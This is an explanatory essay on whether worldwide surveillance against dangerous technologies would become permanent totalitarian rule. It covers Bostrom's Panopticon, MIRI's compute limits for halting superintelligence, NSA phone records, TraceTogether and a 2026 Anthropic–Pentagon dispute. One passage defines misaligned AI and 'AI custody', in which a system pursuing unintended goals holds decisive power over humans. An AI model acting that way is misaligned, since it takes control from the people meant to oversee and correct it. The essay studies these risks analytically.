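# Whether global surveillance run by humans would become permanent totalitarian rule

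## The claim, and what "permanent" means

Stable totalitarianism is a hypothetical future in which an oppressive regime rules all or much of the world for many centuries, and perhaps for as long as people exist. No regime has come near it. Part of the interest in the idea comes from efforts to prevent other disasters. If small groups could cheaply make engineered viruses or similar weapons, governments might have to watch a great many people to stop one of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that only preventive policing and global governance might avert catastrophe in such a world. The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that a world government formed to meet such threats could turn into a tyranny with no free country left outside it.

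### A chain of three steps

The fear combines three claims. The first is that governments will build a worldwide surveillance regime, meaning the institutions, devices and enforcement powers that detect and stop forbidden technological activity. The second is that the regime will become totalitarian, because its own officials widen its aims or because somebody seizes it. The third is that it will then last, because nobody inside or outside can remove it. The chance that all three happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two. With invented odds of one in five at each step, the chance of all three is one in 125.

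Each step can fail independently of the others. States may never agree on worldwide monitoring, or may limit monitoring to their own territory and a few kinds of laboratory. They may also build a worldwide system but limit how it is used. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who imagined an international inspectorate that would search a person's freezer for anthrax in the unlikely event that evidence pointed there. Wright thought this a small sacrifice for not dying in a biological attack. Caplan calls that best-case thinking, but it is a coherent picture of global surveillance without totalitarianism. Even a fully totalitarian regime can end, as Hitler's did after 12 years.

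The order of the steps matters too. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a survey by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a totalitarian regime that emerges, comes to dominate much of the world, and then entrenches itself. Every would-be world conqueror so far has failed at the second stage. In the surveillance version, worldwide reach comes first, by consent, and tyrants later inherit it. 80,000 Hours also recognises this path, because an actor who captured a strong global institution could gain control without using force.

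Caplan doubts that a state would last forever just because it sees everything. He expects better surveillance to root out dissent but not to make totalitarian rule last longer.

### Totalitarian rule, autocracy and policing

An autocracy is any government in which power is highly concentrated. 80,000 Hours cite data from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, which class about half the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens do not vote for party leaders or legislators. A totalitarian regime also demands the subservience of the whole population and tries to control belief and private life as well as politics. Caplan adopts the historian Richard Pipes's list of its usual features: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the means of communication,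 and central command of the economy.

Caplan argues that these features come from an ambition to remake human beings, and that only a small fraction of the twentieth-century regimes' brutality served to keep their rulers in power. Rulers who wanted only to stay in office would therefore have little need for most of what makes a regime totalitarian. Caplan also notes that authoritarian government, the milder kind, has historically been quite durable, so a captured surveillance regime might settle into a lasting autocracy that doesn't try to control what people believe. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping reduced the place of ideology in daily life in China and effectively let peasants farm for themselves. The country moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule while the same party stayed in charge. That counts as an ending if the question is whether totalitarianism would be permanent,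 but not if the question is whether the rulers could ever be voted out.

Intrusive policing differs from both because it is revisable, meaning that the people who live under it can correct, replace or end it. This has little to do with how much the police can see. A government might require cameras in every biology laboratory and read every order for genetic material, and its citizens might still be able to sue the inspectors, publish their abuses, cut their budget and vote out the ministers responsible. Wright's inspectorate would be revisable only if somebody outside it could dismiss the inspectors, which Wright does not specify in his example.

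### Lock-in, dystopia and AI custody

Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as who rules, will almost certainly last for an extremely long time. Writers differ over how long. In *Weak point in most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a world where things like who holds power or which ideology dominates stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". *What is lock-in*, a collection of definitions on the forum LessWrong, includes a plainer one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023): a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

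*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that lasting rule need not be impossible to change. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course at any time but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run state drops sharply. By that definition, a society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has shrunk. The definition based on duration is easier to use for a question about removing rulers, but MacAskill's objection still applies, because a regime that could reform itself but never does lasts as long as one that cannot.

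Lock-in can be harmless or even good. The philosopher Toby Ord has a name for the bad kind. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides existential catastrophes, the events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value. He then sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each in its entry on the subject:

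- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the arrangement. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All of them hate it, and it persists because no one can safely be the first to stop.
- In an enforced dystopia some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional case, and North Korea is arguably a local real one.
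- In a desired dystopia most of the inhabitants are content, and the world is still nearly worthless. Bostrom's example is a technologically brilliant society of machines in which nothing is conscious.

Permanent totalitarian rule through surveillance belongs to the enforced kind, though the distinction is not perfectly sharp. A regime whose officials all privately loathed it but informed on one another out of fear would be close to Alexander's case. MacAskill argues that a dictator with very advanced technology could instead design subjects who endorse the regime, and would then have no need to watch them. Surveillance matters most while some people would still leave or rebel if they could.

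Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it shuts off almost all of humanity's potential. In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, he says that it need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. A regime can therefore be "permanent" in Ord's sense without lasting especially long. If a tyranny fell after 500 years and left people free to recover, it would be a dark age, but if it ended in extinction after the same 500 years, it would be an existential catastrophe.

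A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. AI custody is a future in which humans survive but such a system holds decisive power over them. Forethought's discussion of AI takeover covers both this disempowerment of humanity and its destruction. The comparison with human tyranny is relevant because some of the more radical proposals for global governance would monitor all advanced AI development, partly to prevent such an outcome. AI custody would lock in who holds power, but it need not be totalitarian, since the system might not try to control what its subjects believe.

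### A yearly chance of ending

"Permanent" becomes easier to argue about with a number attached. Let h be the yearly chance of ending: the probability that a regime still in place at the start of a year falls, or changes fundamentally, before the year is out. The regime survives one year with probability 1 − h. If h stays the same, it survives two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and T years with probability

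(1 − h)^T

If h, the chance that a regime ends in any given year, is 2%, the regime has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5). Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. To have an even chance of lasting that long, h would have to be about 0.07% (from (1 − h)^1000 = 0.5), roughly one-thirtieth of 2%.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half of such regimes gone after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
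|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

Small changes in h make very large differences over long periods. Halving h from 2% to 1% only doubles the typical lifespan, but it makes lasting 1,000 years about 25,000 times more likely, though still very unlikely. For a regime to have the same chance of lasting a million years, h would have to be a thousand times smaller than it would for a thousand years.

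The starting figure of 2% is a round number, but a rough count of notorious regimes gives a similar rate. The Nazis ruled for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge, in Cambodia, for four. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years from 1917 and Mao's in China lasted 27, and the Kim family had governed North Korea for 76 when 80,000 Hours wrote. Four of the five regimes ended, over a combined 193 years of rule, which is 2.1% a year. If Soviet totalitarianism ended with Stalin's death in 1953, the rate is 2.6%. Five hand-picked regimes are not enough to establish a rate, and Caplan is right to complain about how few observations there are. He treats the fall of the entire Soviet bloc as basically one data point. The count also includes only regimes that had neighbours, since none of the five ruled the world.

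A constant h is a simplification, and it can mislead in both directions. The risk to a dictatorship may be slight for decades and then jump in the year its leader dies. It may also shrink as the rulers dig in. Forethought call the extreme case "lock-in escape velocity": a government secure for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for another 20, and those to gain another 40. Suppose its chance of getting through each of these stages is 90%. After seven stages it has ruled for 1,270 years, and its chance of getting that far is 48%. Yet in its first decade h was about 1% a year, and at that constant rate it would have had about 3 chances in 100,000 of reaching even its thousandth birthday. So a regime that looks fairly fragile when it is young could still turn out to be very long-lived, provided that its hold really does tighten at each stage. (Whether any human government could manage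 this is another matter; MacAskill's mechanisms lean heavily on advanced AI.)

Ignorance about h has a similar effect. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a new world regime faces the usual 2% yearly chance of falling, but gives a 1% chance that its rulers have found a way to cut that to 0.01%. The observer should then put the chance of a thousand-year tyranny at about 0.9%, some five million times what the 2% rate alone would imply. Nearly all of that 0.9% comes from the unlikely case. Evidence that past dictatorships were short-lived is therefore much less reassuring about a regime with new means of keeping power than about a typical one.

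80,000 Hours traces the fall of past totalitarian regimes to external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession, which is the passing of power from one ruler or ruling group to the next. Each of these contributes to h, and when the separate risks are small, h is close to their sum. As an invented example, foreign enemies might account for 0.7% a year, revolt for 0.3% and succession for 1%. A world regime that had no foreign enemies left and could crush every uprising would have removed half of its total risk. It would still have only 4 chances in 100,000 of lasting 1,000 years, because its leaders would go on dying and their successors might want something else. For rule to become permanent in any useful sense, surveillance would have to push every one of these risks close to zero, or something else would have to remove the risks that surveillance could not.

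## What surveillance against dangerous technology would watch

How useful a surveillance system would be to a tyrant depends on what it watches. A tyrant could use a system that recorded every conversation on Earth to identify opponents, but a register of computer chips would be almost useless for that. The best-known argument for the larger system is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on what a civilisation might need to survive its own inventions.

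### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. People cannot uninvent a technology once they have invented it.

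To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have to tell them why. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities had been destroyed, the police could confiscate glass and batteries, though people would have hidden some. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities keep control through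 paid informants, raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing the materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The default condition has three features:

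- States have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited means of global governance. It has no dependable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate when their vital security interests pull the other way.
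- People and states have diverse motives. Many of them act largely for money, power or convenience, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Changing the third feature seems to him a hopeless defence against weapons that are easy to make. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be, and it may be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million or everybody. That range covers about four orders of magnitude, and a halving is only 0.3 of one, so it would prevent devastation in about 8% of cases. Threats of punishment do not deter people who do not mind dying, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass.

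The two remaining options, policing and governance, deal with different dangers. Policing stops individuals but does little about a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. Bostrom notes that states with tight control over their own people have fought the bloodiest wars. Governance restrains states. Some dangers require both, such as an engineered virus that one person could release and that would kill billions. Every country would then have to watch its inhabitants closely, and a single country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. Some authority would have to make it comply. In Bostrom's account, that authority could even be one dominant superpower that imposes its scheme on everyone else.

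The argument for watching everybody applies to only some of the cases the hypothesis covers. Universal monitoring becomes necessary mainly when a few people can quickly do enormous harm with things anyone can get. Even much worse global warming would not require it, because emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates policing of that strength with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote servers, where AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer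 through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who carry on after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them instead, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

He chose the Orwellian names on purpose. In his system, software blurs intimate body parts and can hold back faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and people also watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, since the cameras could see what people typed and read.

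Whether the tags could stop an attack would depend on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people are allowed to do. Someone assembling glass, metal and a battery might be easy to spot on camera, but it would be harder to tell a dangerous virus from a harmless one in the same kind of dish.

He writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. He does not say which measure of GDP he uses. Monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, which is just under 1% of current world GDP at market exchange rates, roughly $120 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is well over $200 trillion and the share is a little over half of 1%. In 2019, when market-rate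 GDP was nearer $88 trillion, the same cost per person would have come to about 1.2%, so the claim then held only at purchasing power parity.

The weaker part of the claim is the $140 figure, which Bostrom assumes rather than calculates from the cost of tags, servers and staff. The actual cost would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. If it raised one per wearer per year and an officer needed five minutes to dismiss each one, the world would need about 400,000 full-time officers. With one per wearer per day, it would need about 150 million, and at $10,000 a year each, their pay alone would exceed the whole budget. Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but he gives no figures for the savings.

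### Whether Bostrom recommends the system

Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He says he discusses the drawbacks only briefly because they are well known, not because he thinks they matter little. Those he mentions include despots protecting themselves from rebellion and a captured world government never letting anyone try an alternative.

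Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, read him differently, calling extreme preventive policing and widespread surveillance "Bostrom's preferred solution". They cite the box of policy implications at the start of his article, where he claims that a general ability to deal with black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. They also cite a 2021 version for the general public, in which he urges anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. They warn that aspiring autocrats could use such ideas.

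"Preferred" misreports Bostrom's argument, which is about what would be necessary, not whether it would be worth the harm. Cremer and Kemp also say that he dismisses halting certain technologies as "hardly realistic", but he uses those words about halting all technological development. He goes on to favour holding back particular lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Their complaint about presentation is fairer, because a box of policy implications in a policy journal will reach officials who never read the qualifications.

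They have two objections to the system itself. The first is that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, although the programmes they have in mind recorded far less than a camera around every neck would. The second, more serious objection is that the most likely makers of catastrophic technology are armed forces, very large technology companies and powerful states, which also control the surveillance. Tags on eight billion people would not reveal what a government was building in its own weapons laboratory unless a higher authority could inspect the laboratory.

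### Everyone, laboratories or computers

Most proposals for monitoring dangerous technology are much narrower than the Panopticon, and they would leave much less for a future tyrant to use.

| Scope | Whom the monitors watch | What they collect | What else the data could be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at all times | About 8.3 billion people | Video and sound of nearly everything they do | Finding critics, tracing their friends and meetings, blackmail |
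| Selected laboratories and DNA suppliers | Scientists in certain fields and the suppliers' customers | Orders, background checks, records of materials and equipment | Stealing research, keeping political suspects out of science |
| Large computing facilities | Makers, owners and operators of AI chips | Where the chips are and what kind of work they do | Stealing commercial or military secrets, deciding who may use AI |

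For biology, Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff and monitoring scientists in some kinds of laboratory, licensing amateur experimenters, and having suppliers check their customers more strictly. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. The United States already has some controls of this kind. It tightened restrictions on access to dangerous pathogens after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and institutions that handle these pathogens must now assess the suitability of their staff, whom federal agencies also vet. Bostrom sees two gaps. A malicious scientist can move to a country with laxer rules, and the controls focus on samples, although the greater danger increasingly lies in information and technique.

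Monitoring laboratories works only while the dangerous technique remains difficult. Bostrom imagines a period of several years in which only specialists with the right equipment could use a new biological weapon. Closely screening a few laboratories during that period might reduce the risk noticeably. After that, an amateur could make the weapon at home, and laboratory inspectors would miss it. Bostrom therefore describes such measures as partial and perhaps temporary protection.

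Large computing facilities are easier to find. The most capable AI systems are trained on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which a handful of companies make. In 2023 a group of writers debated whether governments should pause AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what a pause meant or whether it would help, but that there was some agreement that states would enforce one by monitoring high-performance chips, leaving smaller models alone or to an ordinary regulator.

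Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. It would prohibit training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about four times as many operations.

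The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 doing low-precision arithmetic at half its rated speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, watch electricity use, make surprise inspections and listen to whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

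None of this requires a camera in anyone's home, and a household with a few gaming computers would fall far below the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the present course is riskier, and they list using AI for mass surveillance and police-state oppression among its dangers.

### Whether an AI ban must keep widening its monitoring

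The objection to this modest scope is that it might expand. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that sustaining a ban without an end date for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. Part of his argument is that a country that broke the ban might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined, and that governments have failed to close even tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. He concludes that a long ban would probably need a world government. *AI pause will likely backfire*, another essay from the 2023 debate, cites him to support its claim that enforcing a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

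The other part of his argument concerns cost. From one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, Barnett infers that it should eventually be possible to train an AI of human ability with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Better algorithms cut the requirement further: in image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given standard halved about every nine months. If the ban stopped only large training runs and progress elsewhere continued at those rates, a forbidden run would soon become cheap. (The table takes two and a half years for the halving of the price.)

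| Length of ban | FLOP needed for what took 10^24 at the start | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^23 | $90,000 |
| 5 years | 10^22 | $2,500 |
| 10 years | 10^20 | $6 |

The nine-month figure is very uncertain and comes from one field, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. But the falling need for compute is a problem for MIRI's plan. At the nine-month rate, a training run at the upper threshold today would need only the lower threshold's compute in about five years. Nobody monitors anything below the lower threshold, and 16 unregistered chips could complete the run in a week. The coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and its inspectors would have to move from data centres to offices and eventually to homes.

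One reader replied beneath Barnett's essay that a pause need not be indefinite to be worthwhile, and that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. A two-year ban would end before its monitoring had to widen much. Barnett largely accepts this, since he argues only against indefinite bans and is unsure about brief ones. But he doubts that a temporary ban would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months and became part of a permanent withdrawal. He thinks that if governments insisted on proof that a new AI system was safe, developers might not be able to supply it for decades.

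His own examples show that some moratoriums last and others don't. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing led to a treaty against tests above ground, and bans on human cloning have also lasted. Neither of the lasting bans needed a police state, but a nuclear test in the open air is hard to hide, and cloning people would not make a country rich. An AI ban could last without wider surveillance if breaches stayed as visible or as unprofitable as these, but Barnett argues that they would become easier to hide while the profits remained enormous.

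A promised time limit does not help MIRI's plan much, because Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They propose slowing the fall in cost. The coalition would track new chip production and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, so the monitors would have to watch people as well as machines.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking that restrictions on AI research are followed, and warns that some may prove undesirable. Companies and researchers with the relevant skills might have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on their work devices, AI review of all their code and checks on papers before publication. Inspectors could interview researchers and search their property under international warrants. Another method would monitor what people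 ask AI systems to do, to catch forbidden research. On a popular chatbot, this could expose private conversations on every subject, unless software screened them and passed on only the suspicious ones.

Such scrutiny might still cover few people. Scher's estimates range from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading AI companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. If 40,000 people were watched, that would be about one person in 200,000, whereas the Panopticon would cover everybody.

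Secret projects are harder to deal with, because the monitors do not know in advance whom to watch. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips would permit such clusters anyway. Intelligence agencies would therefore rely on intercepted communications, informants and sting operations, which are difficult to confine to a list of known researchers. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers would also need to run large tests, which are easier to detect.

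A research ban could buy time without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, and controls on chips kept hardware from improving, the five years in the table would become at least 50. He calls the guess speculative, and progress might well slow by less. He also expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find them.

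Barnett's argument is therefore strong against a ban that covers only large training runs and lasts for decades, but weak against a ban that actually ends after two or three years. MIRI's plan falls between these cases. How much surveillance it would eventually need depends mostly on whether watching tens of thousands of specialists could hold back the spread of better algorithms. If not, the governments enforcing the ban would have to either end it or extend the search to ordinary people's computers.

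## How monitoring powers spread and who could seize them

A surveillance system can become a tool of tyranny in two ways. Its uses can spread gradually as officials open data gathered for one purpose to others, even if nobody intends that result. Or a leader, agency or faction can seize the system and turn it on opponents. 80,000 Hours allows for both, warning that efforts to stop the misuse of new technologies could "slowly or suddenly" empower totalitarian actors.

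### Gradual spread

Data can be put to a new use once somebody holds it in a form that identifies people and a second office wants it and finds a legal or practical way to get it. Suppose inspectors look for forbidden research by logging what people ask AI systems. A detective investigating a murder might ask for one suspect's log, and a tax office might later ask for thousands. Each request can be reasonable, and reusing the logs costs almost nothing because the state has already paid to collect them.

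The office that holds the data can refuse to share it for a new use, a legislature can forbid that use, a court can rule against it, and the public can stop supplying the data. But legislators, judges and the public can act only if they know about the new use, so secrecy removes those three checks.

### The American telephone records

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping agency, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk without a court order. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the government moved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let officials demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret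 and normally hears only the government's side, accepted that nearly everyone's records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which calls would matter. Fourteen of its judges had approved the programme in 34 orders by mid-2013.

The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been automatically comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed that test. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For some months he made the agency get the court's approval before each search, and then the court let it resume approving its own searches, all without the public's knowledge.

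*USA Today* had described the collection in 2006, but the government would not confirm it. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme from secret briefings. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Three months later the *Guardian* published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required a division of the telephone company Verizon to hand over all its call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that division, so it could now prove that the government had its records, and it sued.

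In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it could not find a case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was about to expire, which forced Congress to vote, and in June it passed a law that left the records with the telephone companies. Bulk collection stopped that November, 14 years after it began. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records collected under the narrower system that followed, because the companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It soon stopped using that system.

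The programme is a better example of a legal limit being stretched in secret than of data being reused for a new purpose, since its official purpose remained counterterrorism throughout. The watchdog found no evidence of bad faith or misconduct. But a president who wanted to know which officials were talking to journalists would have found the answer in the same database.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's case is closer to ordinary gradual spread. In March 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, an app for tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19. Phones that came near each other exchanged coded Bluetooth signals and stored them for 25 days. When a user tested positive, health officials could retrieve the stored signals and find the people that user had been near. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data were purely for contact tracing, and the app's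 privacy statement included the same promise.

On 4 January 2021 a junior minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament in answer to a question that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already gave the police a general power to demand evidence, and nobody had exempted the app from it, so no new law was needed. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the code when he made his promise. The police had used the power to get the app's data once, in a murder investigation. By then nearly four in five residents were using TraceTogether, partly because the government had announced that they would need it to enter many public places.

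The public reacted angrily, and within a month Parliament passed a law that still allowed police use but limited it to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The government shut the system down in February 2023, as the epidemic ended, and said it had deleted the data except for records connected with the murder case.

Singapore corrected this after only a question in Parliament, without a leak or a court case, although one party has governed it since 1959 and its main newspapers rarely confront the government. The government also had a practical reason to give way, because contact tracing works badly if people leave their phones at home. Bostrom's freedom tags would remove that leverage, since the police would come for anyone who took one off.

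### The 2026 dispute over Claude

Both of these systems depended on people to examine the data. In 2012 NSA analysts searched the telephone records for only about 300 numbers. An AI system could in principle examine everyone's records, so access to such systems has become a surveillance issue. In January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* (2026), the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models. Anthropic's terms for its AI model Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Anthropic would not give up the two exceptions.

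In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of them. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

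Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", with or without hostile intent. The appeals court also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that the Washington statute also required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain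 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Both cases were about the designations, and neither was about whether mass surveillance of Americans would be lawful. A promise to stay within the law would not settle that question, because the telephone programme ran for nine years with a secret court's approval before an appeals court held that it had no legal basis. There is still a democratic argument for the department's position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and armed forces that need a supplier's permission have given that supplier a veto. For anyone worried about gradual spread, though, that veto is one more way to stop a new use. The appeals ruling on designation weakens the veto, because a company that refuses a use can now lose defence work even if nobody shows that it meant any harm. A refusal also achieves little if a competitor will sell the same thing.

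### The ratchet thesis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that state powers grow in crises and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. He developed this ratchet thesis to explain why the American federal government grew in spurts. According to a summary from the Independent Institute, the book's publisher, national crises eroded the old barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted the emergencies. The F. A. Hayek Program, which is sympathetic to Higgs, lists among these legacies new bureaus, bigger budgets, lasting precedents and a change in what citizens expect of government. That change helps explain why voters do not simply demand the old limits back.

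Surveillance powers grow over repeated crises if governments reverse only part of each expansion. Suppose each crisis doubles the number of databases the police may search, and the government later reverses 80% of the increase. The police can then search 20% more databases after each crisis, and about six times as many after ten.

The evidence that crises generally ratchet up government is weak. *Crises and government*, a statistical study of 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, tracked the size and scope of government for five and ten years after economic crises and found mostly insignificant effects. Inflation and currency crises were even followed by less regulation. Caplan writes in Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered* that he believed Higgs's account for over a decade, until he read a critique by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars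 and had only a mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. These are good objections to a theory of big government, but they count for less against a ratchet in surveillance, because a banking crisis gives governments little reason to read people's letters and wiretapping powers add little to a national budget.

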